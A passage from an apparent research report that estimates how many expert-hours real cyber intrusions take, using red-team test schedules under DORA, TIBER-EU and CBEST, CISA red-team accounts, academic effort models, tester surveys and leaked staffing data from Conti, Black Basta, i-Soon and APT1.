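| Research on threats and the target | 4–6 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Test plan | 2–3 weeks | No separate stage |
| Testing | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks |
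| Closure | 10 weeks, then 8 for final reports | About 4 weeks |

The testing figures aren't quite comparable, because CBEST's 14 weeks include finishing the plan and reviewing the results, while TIBER-EU's 12 weeks cover only active testing.

CBEST's stages add up to 34 weeks, or about eight months. The Bank of England puts the average project at 9 to 12 months, even though the stages often overlap, so a typical project seems to include at least one to four months of delay. The Bank says the timing depends partly on how quickly the firm hires its testers and whether they are available.

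The 12-week minimum comes from regulators' experience with earlier tests and isn't a measurement of how long real attackers take. An earlier version of TIBER-EU, reproduced in *Testing phase red team testing*, gave 10–12 weeks as a reasonable length. The top of that range is now the legal minimum, and the European Commission wants longer tests where the scope or the number of organizations involved requires them.

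DORA requires an external red team to include at least a manager with five years' experience of such work and two testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The team that researches the threats needs a manager and at least one other person. CBEST requires the testing company to have accreditation from CREST, an industry body that also certifies individual testers.

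The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) sets a minimum of three people for a testing team, and the actual size depends on the bank, the scope and the skills needed. It also calls for testing companies to have replacements available, because small teams can run short of staff during holidays.

DORA tests are among the most closely supervised in the industry. After each test, the supervising authority issues an attestation that must give the length of the active phase in calendar days, but it doesn't have to give the number of testers or the hours they worked.

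### What three testers can do in 12 weeks

Three people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks can put in 1,440 hours. That is the most the smallest permitted team could work in the shortest permitted phase without overtime. A test could legally take fewer hours, because the rules set minimums for team size and duration but don't require anyone to work on the test full time.

Some of this time goes to work that a real attacker wouldn't do. The testers must report their progress at least once a week. The ECB also strongly recommends daily meetings, especially during critical parts of the test, and expects the testers to log all their actions. The deductions in the table are assumptions, because the rules don't specify how long this work should take.

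| Item | Hours deducted | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, 12 weeks, 40 hours a week | – | 1,440 |
| Logs and progress reports (4 hours per person per week) | 144 | 1,296 |
| Meetings (2 hours per person per week) | 72 | 1,224 |
| Waiting, leave and other customers (a third of the rest) | 408 | 816 |

The final report isn't in the table because the testers have four weeks after the active phase to write it. An estimate based on the hours billed for the whole project would also have to subtract the time spent on the report, which could reach 480 hours if all three people worked on it full time.

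The deduction for idle time is the largest and the least certain. If the testers were idle or busy elsewhere for two thirds of the remaining time instead of one third, they would spend only 408 hours on the attack. The total would be lower still if the manager spent most of his or her hours supervising instead of testing.

A DORA test must also include at least three attack scenarios, which differ in the attacker they imitate and the methods they use. A single scenario resembles a real intrusion more closely than the whole test does. Dividing 816 hours evenly among three scenarios gives 272 hours each, about a fifth of the 1,440 hours. This average is rough because the testers can run scenarios at the same time and use what they learn in one for another.

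Preparation would add some hours back. Two researchers working full time for 4–6 weeks could spend 320–480 hours studying the bank and its likely attackers, and three testers could spend 240–360 hours on the plan. Real attackers also need to do some of this work, though their plan doesn't need a regulator's approval.

### Two tests by CISA

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published accounts of red-team tests that show how the work progressed over time. One account (CISA, 2024) describes a 2023 test of a large federal agency under a program called SILENTSHIELD. The test lasted about eight months. For roughly the first five, the team imitated a state attacker without warning the defenders. It spent the other three working with the agency's staff to improve their defenses, so an estimate of attacker labor based on all eight months would be far too high.

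During the first phase, CISA's team took full control of one part of the network but couldn't get from there into the part that ran on Windows. It got into the Windows part separately by phishing an employee, and eventually controlled all of that part too. It then used the agency's connections to reach an outside organization. The defenders never noticed the team during this phase, which lasted five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*.

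One person working office hours could put in about 835 hours in five months, but the team probably needed less than that per person. After achieving its initial goals, it tried to get the defenders' attention, which a real spy would have no reason to do, by imitating a wider range of attackers, many of them less skilled.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes the other test, which lasted about three months. A critical infrastructure organization had asked CISA to test it. The team first sent phishing emails to 13 people. One of them ran the malicious files, but a security control that the team didn't know about blocked the attempt. The team then found a way in left over from an earlier security assessment.

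Within a week of getting in, CISA's team had spread to several servers. After about two weeks, it controlled an Active Directory server and could reach nearly every Windows machine in the organization. If the team had three members working 40-hour weeks, they could have worked at most 240 hours in those two weeks, compared with about 1,500 over the whole three months. A ransomware group might have been ready to encrypt the network by then, but CISA's team went on to pursue a list of particularly sensitive systems.

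The defenders detected much of the team's activity only after CISA officially notified them of the weakness the team had used to get in. A week after they began to fix it, they declared an incident. Over several weeks they cut off most of the team's access, leaving it with a foothold on only four machines. The team had to spend time rebuilding its position. Eventually, the team and its contacts at the organization agreed that the defenders would keep watching but stop interfering.

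The notification made the team's work harder, since a criminal wouldn't have told the victim about the weakness, but the agreement to stop interfering made it easier. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

In the same test, the team kept its access to some administrators' workstations for several weeks, checking periodically whether anyone had moved the machines to a more sensitive network. It gained nothing from this and eventually lost access. The wait took up a good part of the three months but probably only a few hours of work.

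The team also never found a path to the network that contained the organization's industrial equipment, so the test gives only a lower limit on the labor needed to reach that network.

### The argument from scope to attacker labor

The inference from the schedule of a test to the labor of a real attacker has four premises:

1. The testers worked about as many hours as the schedule allowed.
2. They spent nearly all of those hours on the attack.
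3. The attack required about that many hours to reach its goal.
4. A real attacker would need about as many hours to reach the same goal.

If all four are true, the scheduled hours are a fair estimate of the labor in a real intrusion.

A testing company could check the first premise against its timesheets, but outsiders usually can't. The actual hours could be lower or higher than it assumes. PTES warns that firms charging too little have an incentive to do an incomplete job, while more conscientious testers may work unpaid overtime.

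The second premise is false for any test that includes meetings and reports. This is the easiest problem to correct, because one can estimate the time they take and subtract it.

The third premise is much weaker. Testers generally work until the agreed end date, so their total hours depend on the contract at least as much as on the difficulty of the attack. The fourth is more plausible for an experienced criminal group with its own tools than for a beginner, who would need longer, or for a state agency that has to build new tools for the job.

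### How tests differ from real attacks

**Price and regulation fix the budget.** This can bias the estimate either way. If testers reach the goal in two weeks and then work for another ten, the total is much too high. If they run out of time before reaching it, the total is too low by an unknown amount. Under DORA, the 12 weeks can also include a limited exercise in which testers and defenders work together, which the European Commission allows as a last resort when the test can't otherwise continue. Counting that exercise as attacker labor would make the estimate too high.

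An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by using the time at which the testers reached each goal instead of the end date. For this reason, CISA's two-week milestone is more informative than its three-month total. But using only successful tests would leave out the hardest targets and make intrusions look easier than they are.

**Testers get help when they are stuck, which makes the estimate too low.** The European rules call this help a "leg-up", and it may be information or direct access to a system. The testers and the bank plan possible leg-ups in advance, with deadlines, so that a team that can't get in doesn't spend the whole test trying.

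Suppose three testers spend four full weeks, or 480 hours, trying to break into a bank and fail, and the bank then gives them access. Those 480 hours are a lower limit on the work this team would have needed to get in, and the actual figure could be much higher. If the bank had given them access on the first day, the test would not have measured the labor of getting in at all. The same is true of practice networks where AI systems start with access.

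The ECB lets banks give testers extra information, partly on the grounds that an advanced attacker with more time could have obtained it. Real attackers may have months to prepare, and knowledge of the internal network is often the hardest thing for testers to get by legal and ethical means. So when a bank hands over a description of its systems, it may save the testers weeks of research that an attacker would have to do. Test reports under DORA must list any such help, known as "leg-ups", so readers can at least see which parts of the attack would have taken more hours without it.

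**Testers look for more than one way in**, which makes the estimate too high. An attacker who finds one can ignore the others, but a customer who pays for a penetration test wants to know about all of them. In the 21-day example, testers might break into the first web application on the second day and still spend the remaining days on the other systems. Red-team tests have less of this problem because they pursue particular goals, but DORA's requirement for at least three scenarios reintroduces some of it. Time spent on reports and meetings also inflates the estimate.

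**Testers have to obey the law and avoid doing damage.** They can't bribe an employee or break into a supplier without permission, and they have to avoid crashing a bank's critical systems. Where a criminal would take an illegal shortcut, testers may need more hours to reach the same goal, which makes the estimate too high. If the lawful route fails, however, they may need help to continue, and the estimate will then leave out some of the labor.

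**Testers don't have to hide from the police, which makes the estimate too low.** They have written permission, so they can rent servers in their own company's name and collect their fee by bank transfer. Criminals have to disguise who is paying for their servers and find a safe way to receive a ransom. Much of this labor is shared across victims, so the shortfall per victim may be small for a busy group. Red-team testers do have to hide from the defenders, so their hours already include that work. If the defenders know about an ordinary penetration test, its hours may leave out that work too.

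Professional testers generally bring tools and methods from earlier jobs, and CISA's team used publicly available software in both tests. Counting only the hours of a test causes little bias when estimating the work of a group that already has its own tools. For an attacker starting from nothing, the estimate could be far too low, possibly by thousands of hours if the operation depends on undiscovered software flaws. The ECB's framework allows for building some tools during a test, so the hours may include a little of this work.

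Testers have to keep working on the organization that commissioned the test, while many criminals look for any organization that is easy to break into. DORA tests also concentrate on large banks and other important financial institutions, which presumably have better defenses than the small firms that made up more than half of Sophos' cases. Labor estimates based on these tests are therefore likely to be too high for ordinary ransomware.

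For ordinary criminal intrusions, the upward biases probably outweigh the downward ones, especially if the estimate uses the full schedule of a bank test. For a state operation that requires new tools and long preparation, the downward biases could easily be larger.

Better data probably already exist. TIBER-EU testers log their actions, and testing companies need to know their staff's hours to set prices. If a company published the hours its testers spent before reaching each goal, along with any leg-ups they received, an evaluator could replace the first three premises with measurements. Customers have good reasons to keep such records confidential, but anonymized totals from a few dozen tests would reveal much less about any one customer than CISA's detailed accounts do.

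## Attacker effort measured in experiments and surveys

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to measure attackers' effort directly by having people break into systems and log their work or by asking professionals how long they take. The results mostly run from a few hours to a few days, far less than the hundreds of hours a bank buys for a red-team test. Much of the difference arises because the experiments and surveys usually cover only one step of an intrusion.

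### Effort instead of time

The idea of measuring attacker effort came from reliability engineers, who describe a machine by how long it runs before it fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues asked whether security could have a similar measure. They concluded that time was rarely the right variable, because a badly protected computer can run for years without a break-in if nobody attacks it. They proposed measuring the effort attackers spend instead.

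Effort can also include work done outside the time an attacker spends on the victim's system. An attacker may practice on a different system, or plant a flaw in a product while it is being developed. A bribe takes almost no time, and its chance of success depends on its size.

Littlewood and colleagues define a security function:

*R(e) = P(E > e)*

Here *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, and *R(e)* is the probability that the system withstands an effort of *e*. In the simplest case, each additional hour of work has the same chance of success no matter how many hours have already failed, so *E* follows an exponential distribution. If the mean effort is four hours, the system has a 37% chance of surviving four hours of attack and a 14% chance of surviving eight.

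Littlewood and colleagues doubt that people attack so regularly. An attacker's chances should improve as they learn about a system and fall as they run out of ideas. Some flaws also let an attacker return repeatedly with little effort, which would make breaches cluster, so the researchers count only the first breach through each flaw.

Their "effort" is broader than expert-hours because it combines money, elapsed time, experience and ability, and they left open how to put these on one scale. They also separated the effort a breach takes from the rate at which attackers spend effort. That rate depends on the active share, so even a perfect measure of effort per breach wouldn't be enough to work out how many days an intrusion lasts.

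### Students who logged their hours

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The researchers invited final-year computer engineering students to attack a network of 22 workstations and a shared server, which other people kept using as normal. The students had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations, so the experiment skipped most of the work of gaining access. They had to fill in a form for each attack, recording the time they spent on it, and another for each breach.

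Thirteen students took part over seven weeks. They filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. Nine students tried the most common method, which required physical access to a workstation, and all nine succeeded. Seven of them then took full control of the whole system. Some students seemed disappointed that it was so easy and stopped taking part.

The experimenters initially planned for at least three to five days of effective work per student over two to four weeks. Assuming five working days a week, the planned active share was 15% to 50%.

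The actual hours were hard to collect. Some students included time spent planning an attack, while others counted only time spent interacting with the system. Several worked on more than one attack at once and couldn't say how long each had taken. Although the students had forms to fill in and an experimenter reminding them, Olovsson and colleagues found evidence that a substantial amount of thinking, planning and general searching went unreported, so the logged hours are probably too low.

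The number of breaches was uncertain too. Some students counted taking over a workstation and then the server as one breach, and others as two. If the whole job took ten hours, the first group would report ten hours per breach and the second group five.

Computer logs couldn't show how many hours the students had worked. They recorded more than 73,000 commands and programs run by the students, but software had launched most of them automatically. One password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on 22 workstations, or about 528 machine-hours, but a person was needed only to set it up and check the results. The hours of human work varied a lot even among students chosen for similar expertise. One student knew that the most common method existed but had to look it up in manuals, and took much longer than most of the others.

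### Three phases of an attack

Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) used this kind of experiment to develop the hypothesis, in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, that an attacker's work has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still getting to know the system, and any breach is mostly luck. In the standard attack phase, they succeed much more often. In the final, innovative phase, they try to invent new attacks, and their success rate falls again. In the pilot, about two thirds of the methods were standard, meaning they relied on existing software or on flaws the students generally knew about.

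A later version, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997), reports that the times between breaches in the standard phase were exponentially distributed. Littlewood and colleagues had doubted this simple pattern, but it holds for only one of the three phases. They expected attackers to learn at the start and run short of ideas at the end, and those effects fall in the other two phases.

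McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) report in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* that experiments suggest two nonprofessional attackers working as a team needed about four hours per breach on average. McQueen and colleagues are unsure whether the four hours are the team's total or the time each member spent. If each member spent four hours, a breach took eight hours of labor. This twofold uncertainty is small compared with others in this subject, but it arises even in a controlled experiment designed to measure effort.

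The average also leaves out most of the learning. *A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments* (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997) describes a university project that seems to be the same exercise. The students began with no special security knowledge, and many knew little about the system they were attacking. The project was supposed to take them 40 to 80 hours over about four weeks, during which they made as many intrusions as they could.

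If a team spends 30 hours learning and then averages one breach every four hours, its first breach takes about 34 hours and its second about four more. An evaluator estimating what a beginner needs should use the 34-hour figure. The four-hour figure better suits a group that already knows the system, but such a group would probably also be better at the attack itself than the students were.

### The time-to-compromise model

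McQueen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory proposed a formula to estimate how long an attacker needs to gain a given level of control over one machine when nobody has run an experiment. Its inputs are the number of known vulnerabilities on the machine and the attacker's skill, from novice to expert. Skill determines how many ready-made exploits the attacker has (50 for a novice, 450 for an expert) and what share of vulnerabilities the attacker can exploit at all (15% for a novice, 100% for an expert).

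The formula is a weighted average of three cases:

*T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)*

With probability *P₁*, the attacker already has a working exploit, and the job takes one day (*t₁*). Otherwise, the attacker tries the known vulnerabilities in turn, looking for an exploit or writing one. Each try takes 5.8 days, and *t₂* is the expected total time. If none of them works (probability *u*), the attacker has to find a new vulnerability or wait for one, which takes *t₃*.

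The chance of having an exploit ready is

*P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)*

where *v* is the number of vulnerabilities on the machine, *m* the number of exploits the attacker has and *k* the number of known vulnerabilities in the world, which was 9,447 in the database the model used.

McQueen and colleagues applied the model to a small industrial control system whose most exposed machine had 19 vulnerabilities. For an expert, *vm/k* is 19 × 450 ÷ 9,447, or about 0.905, so *P₁* is about 60%. An expert can exploit every vulnerability, so one try is always enough and the third case disappears. The estimate is

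*0.595 × 1 + 0.405 × 5.8 ≈ 2.9 days*

The paper gives 55.5 days for a novice attacking the same machine, although its printed equations produce only about 34.

The formula behind the expert's 2.9 days mixes working days with calendar days, so multiplying the result by eight, which gives 23 or 24 hours, does not yield the expert's working time. The one day in the first case is an eight-hour working day. McQueen and colleagues chose it, "somewhat arbitrarily" in their words, after looking at the Chalmers result and another author's remark that preparing a serious attack takes a few days. The 5.8 days are the average calendar time between the announcement of a vulnerability and the appearance of exploit code, which they took from a report by the security company Symantec. This calendar figure accounts for about 80% of the 2.9 days, so only about five of the 24 hours have any connection to attackers'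 working time.

For the same reason, we can't use the 5.8 days to estimate the labor of writing an exploit. Once somebody publishes the code, later attackers can reuse it and need only a little time to adapt it.

The third case contains even more waiting. In the model, an expert facing a machine with no known vulnerabilities needs 21 days. About 15 of these are the average wait for the next vulnerability, which appear at a rate of one a month, and the other 5.8 are for the exploit. The rate doesn't depend on how hard the attacker looks, so the 21 days could include hundreds of hours of research or almost none.

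The model is more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for estimating hours. Security improvements cut the number of serious vulnerabilities a scanner found across the control system from 154 to 21. On the most exposed machine, the number fell only from 19 to 11, and the estimated time an expert attacker would need rose from 2.9 to 3.8 days. A skilled attacker needs only one vulnerability that works, so removing many of the others may add little work.

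McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated the estimates. They also assume that exploits are spread evenly over vulnerabilities, which they say is incorrect because attackers are more likely to have exploits for widespread flaws. One member of their team judged the difficulty of just 20 vulnerabilities to set the shares for each skill level. Later papers that revise the approach include *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) and *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt). Even with a better formula, converting the results into labor would require data on working hours.

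Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, evaluators separately score the time an attack takes, the expertise it requires and the window of opportunity (how much access to the product the attacker needs). A two-day job for an expert and a two-month job for an amateur therefore get different scores for both time and expertise, whereas an estimate in days alone wouldn't show why one takes longer. The scores don't give expert-hours, however, and they describe an attack on one product, while an intruder may have to get past several.

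### What professional testers say

Surveys of professional testers come closer to measuring a whole intrusion. The technology company Nuix interviewed hackers and penetration testers at two conferences, Black Hat and DEFCON. Technology Decisions' *88% of hackers can breach a system in 12 hours* reports that 88% of respondents said they could get into a system within 12 hours, and 81% said they could find and steal valuable data within 12 hours of gaining access. If the same people answered both questions, at least 69% claimed they could do both, going from outside the system to stolen data within 24 hours.

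A 12-hour threshold doesn't distinguish somebody who needs two hours from somebody who needs eleven. A more detailed survey by SANS and the security firm Bishop Fox covered over 300 ethical hackers with different specialties and levels of experience. According to *Most hackers need 5 hours or less to break into enterprise environments*, they needed an average of about five hours for each of four steps: reconnaissance, exploitation, gaining wider permissions and copying out data. They put a complete attack at less than 24 hours, which is consistent with four steps of about five hours each.

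Nearly 60% of the respondents said they could break into a company in five hours or less *once they had identified a weakness*. The five hours exclude the time spent finding the weakness, which may be most of the work, and on a well-defended network a tester may never find one. Headlines that omit this condition make the break-in sound much faster than the respondents claimed.

Self-reported times are probably too short, for several reasons. Testers have a professional interest in seeming fast, and they may remember their best jobs more easily than their average ones. Jobs where they never got in have no finishing time to report. The Chalmers students left out planning time even when reporting attacks they had just made, so people summarizing years of work from memory probably leave out more. People who attend hacking conferences may also be more skilled than the average tester, let alone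 the average criminal.

The five hours could also overstate the work, because a tester who has lunch while a scan runs might count the whole interval. But a tester might equally report how long a team took without multiplying by its size, which would understate the work.

CISA's red team needed about two weeks to take control of an Active Directory server at a critical infrastructure organization, which would be up to 240 hours of work for a team of three. That is ten times the surveys' 24 hours, and the team hadn't yet reached all its goals. The team was also trying to stay hidden, while the survey respondents may have been thinking of ordinary penetration tests. One test can't refute an average over 300 people, but it suggests that the surveys' figure is closer to the time a good tester needs on a cooperative target than to the time a careful intrusion takes.

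### One step or a whole intrusion

Only the surveys attempt to cover an intrusion from start to finish.

| Source | Figure | What it covers | Whole intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonsson and Olovsson, as McQueen and colleagues read the result | About 4 hours per breach for a team of two | The next breach by students who already have accounts | No, one step |
| Jonsson and Janczewski | 40–80 hours expected | Learning, then as many intrusions as possible | No, a mixture of learning and separate attacks |
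| McQueen and colleagues | 2.9 days for an expert | Control of one machine with 19 known vulnerabilities | No, one step |
| Common Criteria | Scores rather than hours | An attack on one product | No, usually one step |
| Nuix survey | Up to 12 hours to get in and 12 more to take data | Break-in and theft | Mostly, though the preparation is unclear |
| SANS and Bishop Fox survey | About 5 hours per step, under 24 in total | Reconnaissance to copying out data | Yes, by the testers' own account |

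Estimating the effort behind a whole intrusion by adding up single steps requires knowing how many steps there were. If an attacker had to make five breaches in a row, and each took a pair of students four hours, the pair would need about 20 hours, or 40 person-hours if both worked throughout. An intruder in an unfamiliar network also has to work out which machines matter, and may spend hours on some that lead nowhere, so the total would be higher than the sum of the successful steps.

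The sum can also be too high. A stolen administrator password may give attackers access to fifty machines, so they may need only one difficult breach and a script to take over all of them. McQueen and colleagues mention a similar problem with their model, which treats each machine separately even if several have the same vulnerability. Multiplying their 2.9 days by fifty would give 145 days for a job that could take an expert less than a week.

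The surveys avoid this problem because they cover the complete attack, but the accuracy of their total depends on the respondents' memory. That total is close to the 20 hours that Huntress found between first access and encryption in ransomware cases. This is weak support for the surveys, because Huntress measured calendar time rather than hours worked and started counting after the reconnaissance.

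## Team size and division of labor

The testers who estimated that a complete attack takes less than 24 hours were describing their own work, and probably left out the people who wrote their tools. Organized attackers employ such people directly, along with managers, negotiators and technical support. Leaks from two ransomware groups and a Chinese hacking company show roughly how many of these people each employed. Dividing the ransomware groups' working hours in a year by their number of victims that year gives a few hundred hours per victim. The people who break in may account for less than half of those hours.

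### Conti's payroll

Conti was one of the largest ransomware groups of 2020 and 2021. In February 2022, after it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher leaked its internal chats. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, reproduce a message in which a manager called Mango gave the group's leader, Stern, a breakdown of the staff:

| Team | People | Pay per month |
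|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to find weaknesses) | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 |

Conti's headcount changed quickly. According to Krebs on Security (2022), Mango reported 62 employees on July 18, 2021 and 87 on July 30. Another 2022 article in the series gives a range from 65 to more than 100. Conti fired many people at a time after security breaches, and low-level staff often left. Mango may also have counted different teams on different days.

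Employees worked five days a week, in shifts that kept somebody available around the clock. Fokker and Tologonov (2022) give the hours as 10:00 to 18:00 Moscow time, which is 40 hours a week, or 2,000 a year with two weeks off. Some staff complained of working for days without sleep, so 2,000 may be too low for them.

Most of the 62 employees in July were junior coders and software testers. A manager told one new tester that the work was "not difficult, but monotonous". The tester's job included checking about every four hours that Microsoft's security software still didn't recognize Conti's malware. The same program can serve many intrusions, so this labor is shared among them, and much of it probably wouldn't count as expert-hours. It is hard to judge the staff's skill from their pay, because the average of $1,800 a month is low by American standards but well above the average Russian salary,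 which Secureworks' *GOLD ULRICK Leaks Reveal Organizational Structure and Relationships* puts at about $540.

Conti also employed hackers, and KELA (2022) lists separate teams for negotiation, IT support and human resources. But the payroll may omit many of the people who broke into victims' networks. Gray and colleagues distinguish the salaried core of a ransomware group, which develops the malware and runs the servers, from its affiliates, who attack victims for a share of the ransom. In 17 Conti payments that were visibly split, the core most often kept 20%. The affiliates must have done a good deal of work that Mango's figures don't include, though their larger share doesn't prove that they did most of it.

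The payments suggest that 81 is too low even for the salaried staff. Addresses that Gray and colleagues linked to salaries received $21.9 million. Spread over the 20 months of chats, that would be about $1.1 million a month, more than seven times the payroll in Mango's message and enough to pay about 600 people $1,800 each. The true number is probably much lower, because a few managers received far more than $1,800 and the addresses may have received money for other things. Still, Gray and colleagues think that Mango's team was only part of the operation.

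### Black Basta's chat accounts

Former Conti members founded Black Basta in 2022, according to Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta's Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* (2025). The group's leaked chats run from September 2023 to September 2024. Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues found 49 accounts in the chats and inferred a role for nearly all of them (*Behind Black Basta*, 2025). They class 21 as core members, who were active for at least 250 days.

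On average, about 22 of the 49 accounts were active at any one time. This figure is the sum of the accounts' periods of activity, 8,471 days, divided by the 377 days of chats. The full count of 49 overstates the size of the staff because some people stayed for only a few weeks and four accounts were active for a single day.

Most messages date from Monday to Friday, between about 8:00 and 19:00, with a long break at New Year. These times show when people wrote to each other, but not how many hours each person worked. Yoshikawa and colleagues say that operations took up only a limited part of members' time, but Flare reports that the leader watched the office staff so closely that they often asked permission to leave their computers for a few minutes. Assuming 2,000 hours a year is reasonable for the office staff but much less certain for everyone else.

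In one exchange on April 5, 2024, a manager gave a caller in Pakistan a list of phone numbers, and the caller reported finishing it 93 minutes later. That time is part of the labor of an attack, but it hardly counts as expert-hours.

### i-Soon and APT1

Team sizes are harder to establish for state espionage. i-Soon is a Chinese company that, according to American prosecutors, hacked foreign targets for China's security agencies. In February 2024, somebody published more than 570 of its internal files. In a sales presentation among them, i-Soon advertises hacking teams of more than 70 people, according to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a report by the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence agency. The presentation lists a research team, three "penetration teams" that break into the targets, and a support team.

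The claim may be an exaggeration. HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* puts the entire company at about 70 employees, some of them in two subsidiaries that dealt mostly with sales and customer support. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* gives a figure of more than 100 employees at times, so the company could have had 70 hackers at its peak, but only if most employees worked on intrusions.

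The indictment charges eight i-Soon employees. It alleges that four of them hacked systems themselves and that the other four were the chief executive, chief operating officer, sales director and head of research. The defendants aren't a random sample of the company's staff, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* notes that the charges are allegations.

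i-Soon allegedly charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Many of its hackers earned less than $1,000 a month, according to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024). Even the lowest price would therefore cover at least ten months of one hacker's pay, or about 1,670 hours. The actual labor could be far smaller, because the price also had to cover managers, failed attempts and any profit.

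A large part of the work may also come after the theft. HarfangLab concludes that i-Soon's main difficulty was processing the data it collected, not breaking in. Someone had to search and classify stolen emails, and the company sold software to help. After a theft, ransomware groups mostly look for documents that will frighten the victim into paying, which probably takes much less time than producing intelligence reports.

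Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) describes a group that Mandiant identified as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant inferred from the group's attack infrastructure of more than 1,000 servers that it had at least dozens of human operators, and potentially hundreds. It separately estimated from the size of the unit's buildings that the unit employed hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. The central building has 12 stories and about 130,000 square feet. At 200 square feet per person (an assumption for illustration), it would hold about 650 people, but floor space doesn't indicate how many of them were hackers.

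Mandiant argued that the hackers would need linguists, malware authors, experts in the targeted industries, and people to pass requests and stolen files between the hackers and their customers. They would also need staff for computers, finance and shipping. This inference is reasonable, but Mandiant didn't observe these people at work.

### Hours per victim

The top-down estimate is simple:

*hours per victim = staff × hours per person per year ÷ victims per year*

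If 100 staff each work 2,000 hours a year and the group hits 400 victims in that time, the average is 500 hours per victim. For Conti, Secureworks' *GOLD ULRICK Continues Conti Operations Despite Public Disclosures* reports an average of 43 new victims a month on the group's leak site in 2021, or 516 over the year. Mango's 81 people could work 162,000 hours in a year, or about 314 hours per listed victim.

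Black Basta listed about 580 victims between April 2022 and January 2025, or roughly 205 a year. Its average of about 22 accounts gives 219 hours per victim, assuming the group attacked at its usual rate during the year of the chats.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. Every row uses 2,000 hours per person.

| Group | Assumptions | Staff | Victims a year | Hours per victim |
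|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | Lowest headcount, twice the listed victims | 62 | 1,032 | 120 |
| Conti | Mango's breakdown, listed victims | 81 | 516 | 314 |
| Conti | Staff inferred from salary payments | 600 | 516 | 2,300 |
| Black Basta | Average number of active accounts | 22.5 | 205 | 219 |
| Black Basta | All 49 accounts working all year | 49 | 205 | 478 |
| APT1 | 50 operators, observed victims | 50 | 20 | 5,000 |
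| APT1 | 50 operators, ten times the observed victims | 50 | 200 | 500 |

The doubled number of victims in the first row comes from a Conti member, who claimed that the group had compromised twice as many organizations as its leak site listed, and that the site listed only those that hadn't paid. Secureworks couldn't verify this, but thought it reasonable to assume that the list was incomplete.

For APT1, Mandiant observed 141 victims over seven years and believed it had seen only a small fraction of the group's activity. The factor of ten in the last row is a guess, so the APT1 figures show little more than that the labor could have been in the hundreds or thousands of hours. They also leave out support staff. i-Soon can't go in the table without a yearly count of its victims.

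None of these numbers separate failed attempts from successful ones. The staff's hours include work on organizations that kept the attackers out, while the leak site lists only successes. Suppose Conti made ten attempts for every listed victim. If each of the nine failures took 10 hours, they used 90 of the 314 hours, leaving 224 for the success. If each failure took 30 hours, only 44 are left. The successful intrusion could therefore have taken more than five working weeks or only about one.

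Some intrusions fail after machines have been infected. According to Krebs on Security, Conti repeatedly lost control of infected machines because somebody had forgotten to pay for a server or a domain name. Conti's payroll covers the work of infecting those machines, but the victims may never appear on its leak site. Espionage attempts also fail. In October 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, i-Soon sent deceptive emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got into none of them.

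The number of attempts is likely to remain the weakest input. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) asked nine experts how AI would change several factors in a risk model. Their answers varied much more for quantities such as attempts per attacker per year than for probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, but it also suggests that experts don't have a firm number of attempts in mind.

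### Shared labor and bought access

The table divides Black Basta's 219 hours by role, based on the group's account list. Each division's share is proportional to how long its accounts were active.

| Division | Accounts | Average active at once | Hours per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and senior command | 7 | 6.3 | 62 |
| Technical staff (malware, servers, passwords) | 9 | 4.7 | 46 |
| Data publication, negotiation and finance | 6 | 2.3 | 23 |
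| Operational unit (gaining access, exploring, deploying ransomware) | 26 | 9.1 | 89 |

(The remaining account sent one message, and its role is unknown.)

By this division, the operational unit did about 40% of the work. The division is imprecise because some accounts in that unit developed software, several senior commanders took part in intrusions, and the password specialists worked on data from particular victims. But 89 hours is probably a better guess than 219 for the labor of the people directly attacking a victim, and it still includes their failed attempts.

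Labor shared across many targets is hard to assign to one victim. In December 2023, for example, one Black Basta member sent about 400,000 spam emails in half an hour. Split among the recipients, that half hour comes to almost no time each. But if only one recipient's employer became a victim, the full half hour counts toward that intrusion, as does the time spent preparing the emails and the servers that sent them.

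The 219 hours leave out the work behind what Black Basta bought from other criminals, which Flare says included spam campaigns, exploits, hosting and access to already compromised networks. Some affiliates also had their own teams, and the total excludes work by team members who didn't appear in the chats. The same problem arises whenever one group hands an intrusion over to another, however short the hand-off time.

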